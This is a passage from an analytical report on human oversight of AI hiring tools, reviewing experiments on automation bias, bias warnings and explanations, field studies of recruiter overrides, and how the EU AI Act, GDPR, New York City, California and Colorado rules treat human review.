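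Older flight-simulation experiments had more success. People held responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. The students in the hiring task had little at stake, and nobody really asked them to justify their choices. A recruiter whose manager reviews a sample of decisions every month might respond differently.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, analysed the order in which participants clicked through a dashboard. The data appear to come from the same experiment, with the same number of people, the same two jobs and the same kinds of planted error, so they aren't independent evidence. In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no profiles and relied entirely on the first screen. None of the people who did this made an error-free selection.

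In the other 155 selections, people who spread their attention evenly across applicants chose better than those who concentrated on a few. Neither message changed the strength of that link, though a message could improve everyone's choices without affecting it.

In the same analysis, the error warning was significantly related to selection quality in its own right, which seems to conflict with Kupfer's result. But Malin and colleagues left out the 31 selections made without opening a profile and counted two selections by the same person as independent. Both choices could distort the result, so Kupfer's simpler comparison is probably more reliable.

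The ranking itself also affected what people looked at. For the first job, 36 of the 93 participants opened the top-ranked applicant's pages more often than anyone else's. Malin and colleagues suggest showing applicants unranked or in random order, but they haven't tested this. It would at least remove the ranking's influence, which a warning in the instructions has to overcome.

### Reassuring people that the tool is fair

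In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, Hofeditz, Clausen and colleagues (2022) tested almost the opposite of a bias warning. Some of their 194 participants read in an explanation that the developers had made diversity an important focus, that the tool used objective criteria, and that it aimed to encourage more ethical decisions. About two-thirds of the participants were students, and 55 had experience in human resources.

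For each of three jobs, participants chose between two applicants in six rounds. In three of those rounds, one applicant belonged to a group that often faces discrimination in Germany: people with Turkish names for an IT job, people in their fifties for a project-management job and women for an accounting job. Both applicants had the same total number of stars for their qualifications. Some participants also saw a label showing that the AI recommended the applicant from the disadvantaged group.

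The table converts the average scores into the share of choices that went to those applicants.

| What participants saw | Turkish name | Older | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 64% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 60% | 63% | 49% |
| Recommendation only | 66% | 78% | 59% |
| Both | 81% | 75% | 66% |

Without the explanation, the recommendation significantly raised the share of older applicants and women that people chose. The share of applicants with Turkish names fell slightly, but not significantly (*p* = .47), although Hofeditz and colleagues discuss the fall as if it were real and suggest algorithm aversion as a cause. The explanation made the recommendation significantly more effective for applicants with Turkish names, but not for older applicants or women. Part of that result arises because people who saw only the explanation chose applicants with Turkish names less often than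 any other group did.

Hofeditz and colleagues conclude that AI recommendations can reduce discrimination against older people and women, but participants who saw no recommendation showed little discrimination. They chose the older applicant 64% of the time and the woman 48% of the time. The recommendations mostly moved choices further from an even split, though an even split may not be exactly neutral because some applicants suited the job better than others.

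Age influenced some participants. About 13% of the reasons participants gave for the project-management job mentioned age, and nearly all of those favoured the younger applicant. Among participants with HR experience, 18% of the reasons mentioned age. A recommendation that counters this preference could be useful, but the experiment can't show whether it leads to better hires, because neither applicant was clearly the right choice.

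Unlike a warning, the same reassurance could also make selections less fair if it made recruiters more willing to follow a biased tool. Participants had no way to check whether the tool promoted diversity.

### Gendered words in an explanation

A display can warn of bias implicitly, by showing that the tool relied on something it shouldn't have. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and predicted each person's occupation with help from an AI. Explanations highlighted the words behind the AI's recommendation, which in some explanations plainly indicated gender and in others seemed relevant to the occupation.

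The gendered words prompted people to override recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, which can make the errors fall more evenly on men and women. People overrode more often, as in the middle column of the payroll example, but the explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

When the highlighted words seemed relevant, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced its stereotyped errors. This matters for hiring because a tool can discriminate through words that look relevant. For example, "part-time" may be relevant to experience but also more common on women's résumés. If a vendor removed "she" and "women's" from the model, the explanation would no longer highlight them, but most of the bias could remain. Recruiters would then have less reason to object to recommendations that were almost as unfair as before.

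### A fairness chart in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Half were Black and half were white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart, in varying order. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased against one racial group and which features contributed to the bias.

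The researchers built the cases from real criminal records. They made four versions of each record, attributed to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so race and sex were unrelated to whether a person had reoffended. The AI's recommendations were simulated and were right half the time. The charts were also simulated, and their contents were set by random numbers.

The researchers measured fairness by calculating how differently each participant treated the two races and the two sexes, regardless of which group did better. The coin-toss row, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows the average gap for someone who decided every case by tossing a coin and so had no bias.

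| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in parole denials by race (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in parole denials by sex (points) | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap from tossing a coin (points) | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |

The gaps were significantly smaller when people used the AI with the chart than when they decided alone, and overall accuracy stayed the same. Daish and colleagues describe the improvement over the AI without the chart as marginal. Agreement with the AI, their measure of automation bias, did not fall significantly (*p* = .31). Participants found the version with the chart harder to use.

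The gaps would shrink even if nobody became fairer. In eight decisions, a participant judges only four people of each race, so denying parole to three in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 people of each race, chance differences are much smaller. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, chance differences that favoured opposite groups could not cancel out. The coin-toss figures are very close to the reported gaps by race.

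Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran before the experiment. This result is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures. The chart may still have helped, but a convincing test would use the same number of decisions in each condition, or compare average gaps without discarding their direction.

The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the chart. This apparent improvement is hard to reconcile with the flat accuracy. Half of the parole candidates had reoffended, so a group that is right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of its denials. The 45% may reflect averages for people who denied parole only once or twice, which would make this measure unreliable as well.

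### "You may be biased"

The parole charts were random, so people could not have used them to work out which recommendations to distrust. If the charts made decisions fairer at all, they may have done so by making people watch their own judgement. Daish and colleagues suggest that participants were more willing to counter bias when it seemed to come from the AI. They cite a 2024 paper by Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge titled "People see more of their biases in algorithms". If that holds for recruiters, they could find it easier to accept a warning that the tool may be biased than one about their own bias, even when they are the main problem.

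None of these experiments tested a direct message about the recruiter's own bias. Wilson and colleagues came closest by giving people an implicit association test before screening, but the test had no significant effect on how closely they followed the tool.

Believing that bias exists may matter more than seeing a warning about it. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in AI-assisted writing, cites a 2019 study by Régner and colleagues that found that committees with implicit biases promoted fewer women when they did not believe gender bias exists. This finding links beliefs to decisions, but a one-line warning on a screen may not change beliefs, and the recruiters who most need it could easily dismiss it.

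## Do recruiters' overrides improve hiring in practice?

In the main field study, managers who more often overrode a job test's advice hired workers who left sooner. This suggests that recruiters sometimes override a tool for reasons other than knowing better. But the study covers one kind of simple job and doesn't measure fairness. Other field evidence suggests that people can catch scores based on faulty data, and that they may treat men and women more equally than an algorithm does. None of these studies tested a confidence display, an explanation or a bias warning, so they show only how people perform when they are free to override a tool.

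### Five people who didn't get the job

Suppose an employer has 20 vacancies and a tool recommends 20 applicants. The recruiter accepts 15 of them and replaces the other 5 with people the tool ranked lower. A year later, 12 of the 15 and 4 of the recruiter's 5 are doing well, a success rate of 80% in both groups.

Whether the overrides helped depends on the five people the recruiter turned down. The employer gained one good worker if three of them would have done well, and lost one if all five would have. It can't find out which, because those five work somewhere else. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are known only for the people who were selected.

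Recruiters may also know things that aren't in the data, such as the reason for a gap in someone's work history. In the employer's records, an override based on that knowledge looks the same as one based on a whim. Some overrides have little to do with an applicant's quality, as when a recruiter favors someone who shares a hobby. Sometimes the records appear to show an override when the recommended applicant had actually taken another job.

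### Green, yellow and red applicants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same type of low-skilled service work, which they don't name but compare to data entry, test grading and call-centre work. The firms began using an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and responses to job scenarios. The test's maker rated applicants green (high potential, 48% of applicants), yellow (moderate, 32%) or red (lowest, 20%) based on their answers. HR managers saw the rating alongside the résumé and interview. Their employers encouraged them to consider it but let them hire anyone.

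The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive because the firms paid to train new hires for the first few weeks, and half of those who had left did so within 99 days.

Among workers who had left, those the test rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers estimate that introducing it lengthened stays by just over 25% overall. (NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary that seems to describe an earlier draft, gives about 15%.) Managers kept their discretion throughout, so at least some of them must have used the test well.

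### How to count an exception

In this study, a manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. The researchers counted every such pair among applicants whom the same manager was considering at the same location in the same month, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made.

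Suppose 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for four jobs. A manager who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over the other seven greens for the yellow, which counts as 7 exceptions. The maximum is 64, because hiring all four reds would pass over 16 better-rated applicants four times. The manager's exception rate is therefore 7/64, or 11%. A manager who hires two greens, one yellow and one red makes 8 exceptions with the yellow and 13 with the red, for a rate of 21/64, or 33%.

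The average rate was 22%, but this isn't the share of decisions in which managers overrode the test. In the example, the manager with a rate of 11% gave a quarter of the jobs to applicants who weren't green. A manager who hired at random would have a rate of about 32%, assuming the average mix of colours and the average hiring rate of 19%. The managers' choices were therefore closer to random than to following the test strictly, although some green applicants may have turned down offers.

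### More exceptions, shorter stays

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed for 6% to 7% less time. The researchers estimate that a firm staffed by managers who made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who made many (the 90th percentile).

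Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. The test increased the time hires stayed in the job by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The researchers interpret this with a model in which a manager's rating of an applicant is a weighted average of two things: the applicant's value to the firm, and anything else that attracts the manager, including a mistaken impression from the interview. Managers make more exceptions if they have better private information about the applicant's value to the firm, but also if they give the other factors more weight. If no manager gave those factors any weight, the managers who made the most exceptions would be the best informed, and their hires should stay longer. Their hires left sooner, so the researchers conclude that some exceptions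 came from bias or mistakes.

The study also includes a few of the missing outcomes, because the firm hired some applicants in a later month after a manager had passed them over. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer when reds had been hired first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is the closest the study comes to following the five rejected people in the example. But it covers only applicants the firm eventually hired, who may have been better than those it never hired.

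### Would fewer overrides be better?

The result comes from comparing managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer. Those who made fewer may have chosen the right exceptions, so the result doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake or that managers should never make one.

The data also don't include job offers. If green applicants at some locations often declined offers, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would appear to have made an exception. The researchers got similar results when they used only cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which cover 84% of hires. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since several green applicants could still have declined. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so some may have had weaker green applicants than others in ways the data don't show.

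There is no sign that managers who made exceptions were choosing faster workers who happened to leave sooner. In data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, those hired by managers with higher exception rates were slightly less productive, if anything, and the difference wasn't significant.

It is less clear how far this applies to other jobs. These workers did one task each and didn't work in teams, and the HR managers generally didn't supervise them. A recruiter who knows which team an applicant would join may have more useful information. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would be a mistake when managers have valuable information.

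### Recruiters and AI score the same interviews

Researchers can also get around the missing outcomes by following all the applicants, wherever they end up working. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in the United States and had 1,019 applicants complete a recorded interview. A widely used commercial AI tool scored the transcripts. Four professional evaluators from a recruitment firm scored the recordings on the same criteria, without knowing that an AI was also scoring the applicants. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them.

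The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was when an applicant's score was one standard deviation higher. The last column shows what the recruiters' score added once the AI's score was known.

| Outcome | AI's score | Recruiters' score | Recruiters' score, allowing for the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Employed (if unemployed before) | +7.9 | +1.2 | −2.0 |
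| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | −4.0 |

If the last column is right, a recruiter who overrides this AI based on the same interview would rarely improve the decision. The researchers suggest that the recruiters did worse because an early impression may have influenced their later scores. Recruiters' scores for later answers had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI.

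But the evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that the AI predicts success "substantially better". The researchers registered the first two outcomes in advance, and on both the AI's lead over the recruiters was significant only at the 10% level. The AI's score also explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, so neither score predicted much. The study had only four evaluators, which makes it hard to tell whether recruiters in general would do as badly.

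The outcomes also measure whether applicants got a job, not how well they did it. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so the AI's score may partly predict which applicants similar software recommends to other employers. Some applicants may already have had a senior title when they applied.

The recruiters in this experiment never saw the AI's scores, so they couldn't override them. Their average accuracy doesn't show how good their decisions would be if they overrode the AI only when they noticed something the AI couldn't detect, such as an applicant who had misunderstood a question.

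### When the score itself is wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child welfare, suggests that people can be good at this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to recommend an investigation. A tool shows them a risk score calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some incorrect data, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers could later work out what the tool should have shown, so they could identify the wrong scores without knowing what happened to each child.

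The workers showed appropriate reliance on the tool. After the county introduced it, they made decisions that were closer to its scores, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This was probably possible because the workers had heard what the caller was worried about, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves. If a score seemed low for a family with a long history of reports, they could see that history.

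This is consistent with the hiring results. A score counted as "wrong" in this study if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, so the study doesn't show that the call workers could outperform a tool that was working properly. They were noticing that something had gone wrong with the inputs, while the HR managers in Hoffman's study were overriding a test that, as far as anyone knows, worked as intended.

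Hiring software has similar faults. For example, it may give a "Low" rating to an application written in another language. Recruiters can't spot this from the ranking alone, but they can if they open the résumé, even if they are bad at predicting who will stay.

### Men and women on a Danish platform

Overrides might also make selections fairer, whether or not they improve quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, the system has first shown them 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm. They can open this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender.

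The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Their measure is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of available men. If recruiters contacted 8 in every 10,000 women and 10 in every 10,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8, and equal treatment by this measure would be 1. To judge the algorithm alone, they took as many of its top recommendations as the recruiter had actually contacted for that vacancy. (They inferred many candidates' gender from first names, but the trends were the same among people who had stated it.)

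| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who opened the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters are fairer than the algorithm, and that the two together are fairest of all. The first conclusion has better support. For the vacancies where recruiters opened the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the algorithm's top recommendations and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the list. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap. Nor can a more balanced selection further down the list, since the ratio for all 100 recommendations was only 0.66.

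The benefit of combining the two is more doubtful, because recruiters decided when to open the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The published averages imply that the algorithm's top recommendations had a ratio of about 0.68 for vacancies where recruiters skipped the list, compared with 0.71 where they opened it. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters chose anyone, and the combination's whole advantage is only 0.04. The paper's text gives that advantage as 0.063, but this figure matches the later searches (0.876 compared with 0.813) rather than everyone the recruiters contacted.

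It is also unclear how recruiters reduced the imbalance without seeing anyone's gender. The researchers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for variety, perhaps unconsciously. They also think the algorithm may have learned biases from the period when recruiters could see names and photographs. If so, hiding those details may have changed the recruiters' behaviour while the algorithm, which nobody retrained during the study, kept reproducing their earlier choices.

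An overall ratio closer to 1 doesn't necessarily mean fairer treatment in each occupation, because large gaps in opposite directions could offset each other. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executive management. The researchers also compared everyone with an available CV, not just people qualified for the job.

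Jobindex doesn't know who got hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' choices were better. The nearest measure is how many candidates replied positively, which had almost no relationship with the gender ratio (*r* = 0.067). Contacting women more equally therefore wasn't linked to fewer positive replies.

The direction of bias depends on the tool. In the Monash experiment, men made up 59% of the applicants, 42% of the AI's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters' top group, so a recruiter overriding that AI might well have moved the shortlist towards men.

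### In control of what?

These studies assume that recruiters know what the tool recommended and can decide otherwise. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring for *Resume-ing Control*. Most said they were in charge, and one called herself "the deciding factor", but the practices they described often left them little to decide.

One recruiter had an internal AI tool do the first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them on to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and was responsible for the result.

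Recruiters may be responsible for hiring decisions they don't fully control, though. Suppose an agent approves 15 of 100 applicants and the recruiter looks only at those 15. The recruiter can reject someone the agent wrongly approved, but can't correct any wrong rejections among the other 85. Those mistakes are hard to notice because all the evidence of how well the agent works comes from the 15 it approved, which is known as the selective labels problem.

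The person who makes the final choice may see even less. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and hardly anyone read the transcripts, though they were available. Other recruiters used AI to write the job description, interview questions or scoring rubric. It is much harder for a hiring manager to object to a question missing from the interview than to disagree with a recommendation.

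Recruiters mostly described pressure to use AI, not orders to agree with it. One company had set a goal of using AI to be more productive the following year. Recruiters also saw colleagues filling vacancies faster and had to deal with large numbers of applications written with AI. This pressure may still lead recruiters to agree with the AI, because a tool saves time only if they don't redo its work.

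Some recruiters did resist the AI's recommendations, but not always for good reasons. When a résumé matched the job description too neatly, they suspected that the applicant had used AI, and several fell back on gut instinct or their sense of cultural fit. Such judgments could catch an exaggerated résumé, but they could also lead recruiters to reject someone who really is a close match, and they are easily affected by the bias that Hoffman's model calls *k*. One participant admitted that her own hiring was open to such bias. By contrast, another hadn't wanted to hire an applicant whom a member of her team already knew, but changed her mind after the applicant was shortlisted by ChatGPT and did well on a take-home test.

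Recruiters haven't always felt so much in control. In Li and colleagues' interviews, from 2020, people who used AI to search for candidates complained of having too little control. Enthusiasm varied, though, and one participant had paid for such software themselves when their employer refused. Someone who keeps adjusting a search may notice when the software doesn't respond, whereas a filter or a summary gives them fewer chances to notice. Both studies are small and rely on what people remembered and chose to tell, so the difference may just reflect who took part.

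Records of what recruiters did would be better evidence, but none of these hiring studies reports a logged override rate. Hoffman's 22% is a share of applicant pairs. For 37% of vacancies at Jobindex, recruiters skipped the algorithm's list rather than considering its recommendations and disagreeing. The rates at which people follow advice in laboratory studies are not a substitute, because participants usually have to look at every case. An employer's log could overstate agreement if it recorded only final decisions, because a recruiter who never opened the rejected applications would appear to have agreed with every rejection.

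## What does the law ask of the display and the human reviewer?

The European Union's AI Act will require employers to assign competent people to oversee their hiring tools, and those people must be able to understand and override a recommendation. The main duties start in December 2027, and the Act doesn't set a number of mistakes that reviewers have to catch. Under some other laws, whether the rules apply depends partly on human review, so an employer may avoid certain duties by giving a recruiter the final say.

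### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In recruitment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include tools for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that rates résumés is clearly high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never tools that profile people, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work.

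McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement alone doesn't change whether a tool is classified as high-risk. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes that decision.

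Article 13 requires the software's maker, which the Act calls the provider, to give the employer instructions that describe the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The article requires this stated accuracy but not a confidence display for each applicant, so a provider could put an overall figure of 80% in the instructions and show the recruiter only a letter grade. The instructions must also help the employer interpret the output, which arguably includes warning that a fit score of 62 is not a 62% chance of being right, though the recruiter may never read them.

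Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, the provider must supply the tool in a way that enables them to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
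- stop it safely.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. A provider could display a sentence about automation bias and claim to have met that requirement, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise without testing how people behave.

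The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also monitor the tool, keep any of its logs that they control for at least six months, and tell applicants that the tool is being used on them. An employer that expects a recruiter to review 300 applications in an afternoon has arguably not provided the necessary support, but the article sets no minimum time per applicant. The logs may not reveal the problem, because they can miss overrides made outside the software.

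The provider has to help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, but the employer controls the workload and deadlines that make people likely to accept advice without checking it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, applicants can ask for an explanation if an employer bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly set out the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of top factors might cover the tool's role but leave out the recruiter's reasons for agreeing with the tool.

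### When the duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed most of them. The relevant parts of Chapter III, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26, will now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

Many tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider put a tool on the market before that date, the Act applies to its provider and users only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Hiring software changes often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates are significant. Adding a language model that writes explanations could well count, but not if the provider adds it in November 2027, before the cut-off.

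The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, in a version from before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, applicants may already have the right to an explanation. But an employer can reasonably argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under this article, because the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older tools also covers the whole Act, and every tool now in use reached the market before the cut-off.

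### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The law's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer might assume it can avoid the article by having a recruiter click "reject".

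That assumption is less safe since the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but wouldn't reveal how it had weighted her data, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on this finding of fact. The same kind of score might not count as an automated decision if lenders often ignored it.

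When a score counts as a decision, Article 22 forbids it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Suppose a tool rates 70 of 100 applicants as "limited match" and the recruiter rejects 68 of them. This looks much like SCHUFA. One difference is that hiring-software companies usually process data on the employer's behalf, so the employer may be answerable for both the score and the rejection. The judgment was about a credit agency, and a court might treat an employer differently. The judgment also set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

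A high rate of agreement can occur whether or not the recruiter relies on the tool. One recruiter might reject all 68 at once without opening a file. Another might read every résumé and reject 66 of the 70 even without seeing the ratings. The final records would look almost the same, although the ratings would have changed few decisions in the second case. The employer could tell the two cases apart by hiding the ratings for a random sample of these applicants. If the recruiter still rejected about 94% of them, compared with 97% when the ratings were visible, the ratings would have had little effect.

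Without such a test, an employer worried about Article 22 has a reason to encourage overrides of any kind. A few arbitrary overrides would make the recruiter look more independent but could easily make the selection worse. In Dell'Acqua's study, most of the overrides recruiters made with the 85% tool were mistakes.

The rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these proposals as still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment took effect.

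### New York City and the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool before using it. The audit compares the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't examine what recruiters do with those results.

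The law covers a tool only if its score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that uses the score as one of several criteria, and gives it no more weight than the others, can therefore leave the tool unaudited.

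But a criterion's formal weight can differ greatly from its influence. Suppose an employer weights the fit score at 30% and the recruiter's ratings of experience and of the cover letter at 35% each.

| | Fit score (30%) | Experience (35%) | Cover letter (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76.0 |
| Second applicant | 40 | 80 | 75 | 66.3 |

The recruiter preferred the second applicant on both counts, yet the first ranks well ahead. If recruiters give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 while fit scores range from 10 to 95, the fit score will largely determine the order despite having the lowest weight. Informal use is even harder to assess. Participants in Wilson's experiment were not told how much weight to give the recommendation, and the most biased tool determined about 81% of their choices for high-status jobs.

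Outsiders can't easily tell which employers are breaking the law and which have decided that it doesn't cover them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may not use AI hiring tools, and some may have concluded that their recruiters have enough discretion that the law doesn't apply.

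### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that treat human review in opposite ways. Its employment-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that make a decision or help a person make one, so an employer is still responsible for a discriminatory tool when a recruiter makes the decision. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

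The state's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such tools must comply from January 2027. The rules are unusually specific about what counts as human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects a whole page of applicants without opening their files would probably fail this test, while one who opens each résumé and always agrees with the tool might pass.

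Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions such as hiring. Rejected applicants would get the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 while it considered changes, so these requirements may no longer be current.

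### What the rules assume about reviewers

| Rule | What has to be true for it to improve decisions |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information given to the employer reaches recruiters and helps them interpret a rating |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who know about automation bias are less prone to it, and can spot faults |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Trained people with authority to override use it well |
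| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicants can recognise a mistake from the explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person's involvement makes the decision better or safer |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Recruiters give the score no more influence than its formal weight |
| California's privacy rules | A reviewer who considers other information judges independently |
| Colorado's 2024 law | A person reviewing an appeal can correct the original error |

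The assumption about awareness has the weakest support. Students who were warned about errors checked more but did not clearly choose better. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals who knew their model used gender followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Detecting faults is more promising, since child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could look up families' records, were less likely to follow faulty scores. Access to the underlying information may therefore matter more than a notice about bias.

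The power to override a tool's recommendations is not enough. The managers in Hoffman's study used it freely, and those who used it most hired people who left sooner. Recruiters also can't override a rejection if they never see the applicants the tool screened out.

Explanations to applicants differ from explanations to recruiters because applicants know their own history. An applicant with three years of payroll experience will notice at once if the explanation cites a lack of it. The poor results with recruiters therefore don't show that Article 86 will fail. But an applicant can't see how the tool treated everyone else, and a written reason may omit the factor that mattered, as Karvonen and Marks found with race and gender.

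### Accountability without better accuracy

Human oversight could be worth having even if it never makes selections more accurate. A rejected applicant needs someone to question, and a court needs someone who can give reasons and produce records. This concern was part of the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant couldn't demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have that information. This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the score was.

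Suppose a tool misses an applicant's payroll experience because the résumé calls it "accounts support", and the recruiter misses it too. The applicant complains, and someone with authority rereads the résumé and offers an interview. The recruiter's review didn't improve accuracy, but the employer still corrected the mistake because a person was there to receive the complaint. An employer persuaded by this argument might spend less time having recruiters confirm every recommendation and more time handling complaints properly.

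European law only partly supports such challenges. Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation but not to have the decision reconsidered, and the GDPR's right to contest a decision applies only to solely automated ones. When a recruiter reads the file and agrees with the tool, as is usual, the applicant may have no right to reconsideration under either law, though discrimination law still applies. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc published an assessment in which it expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because the article overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

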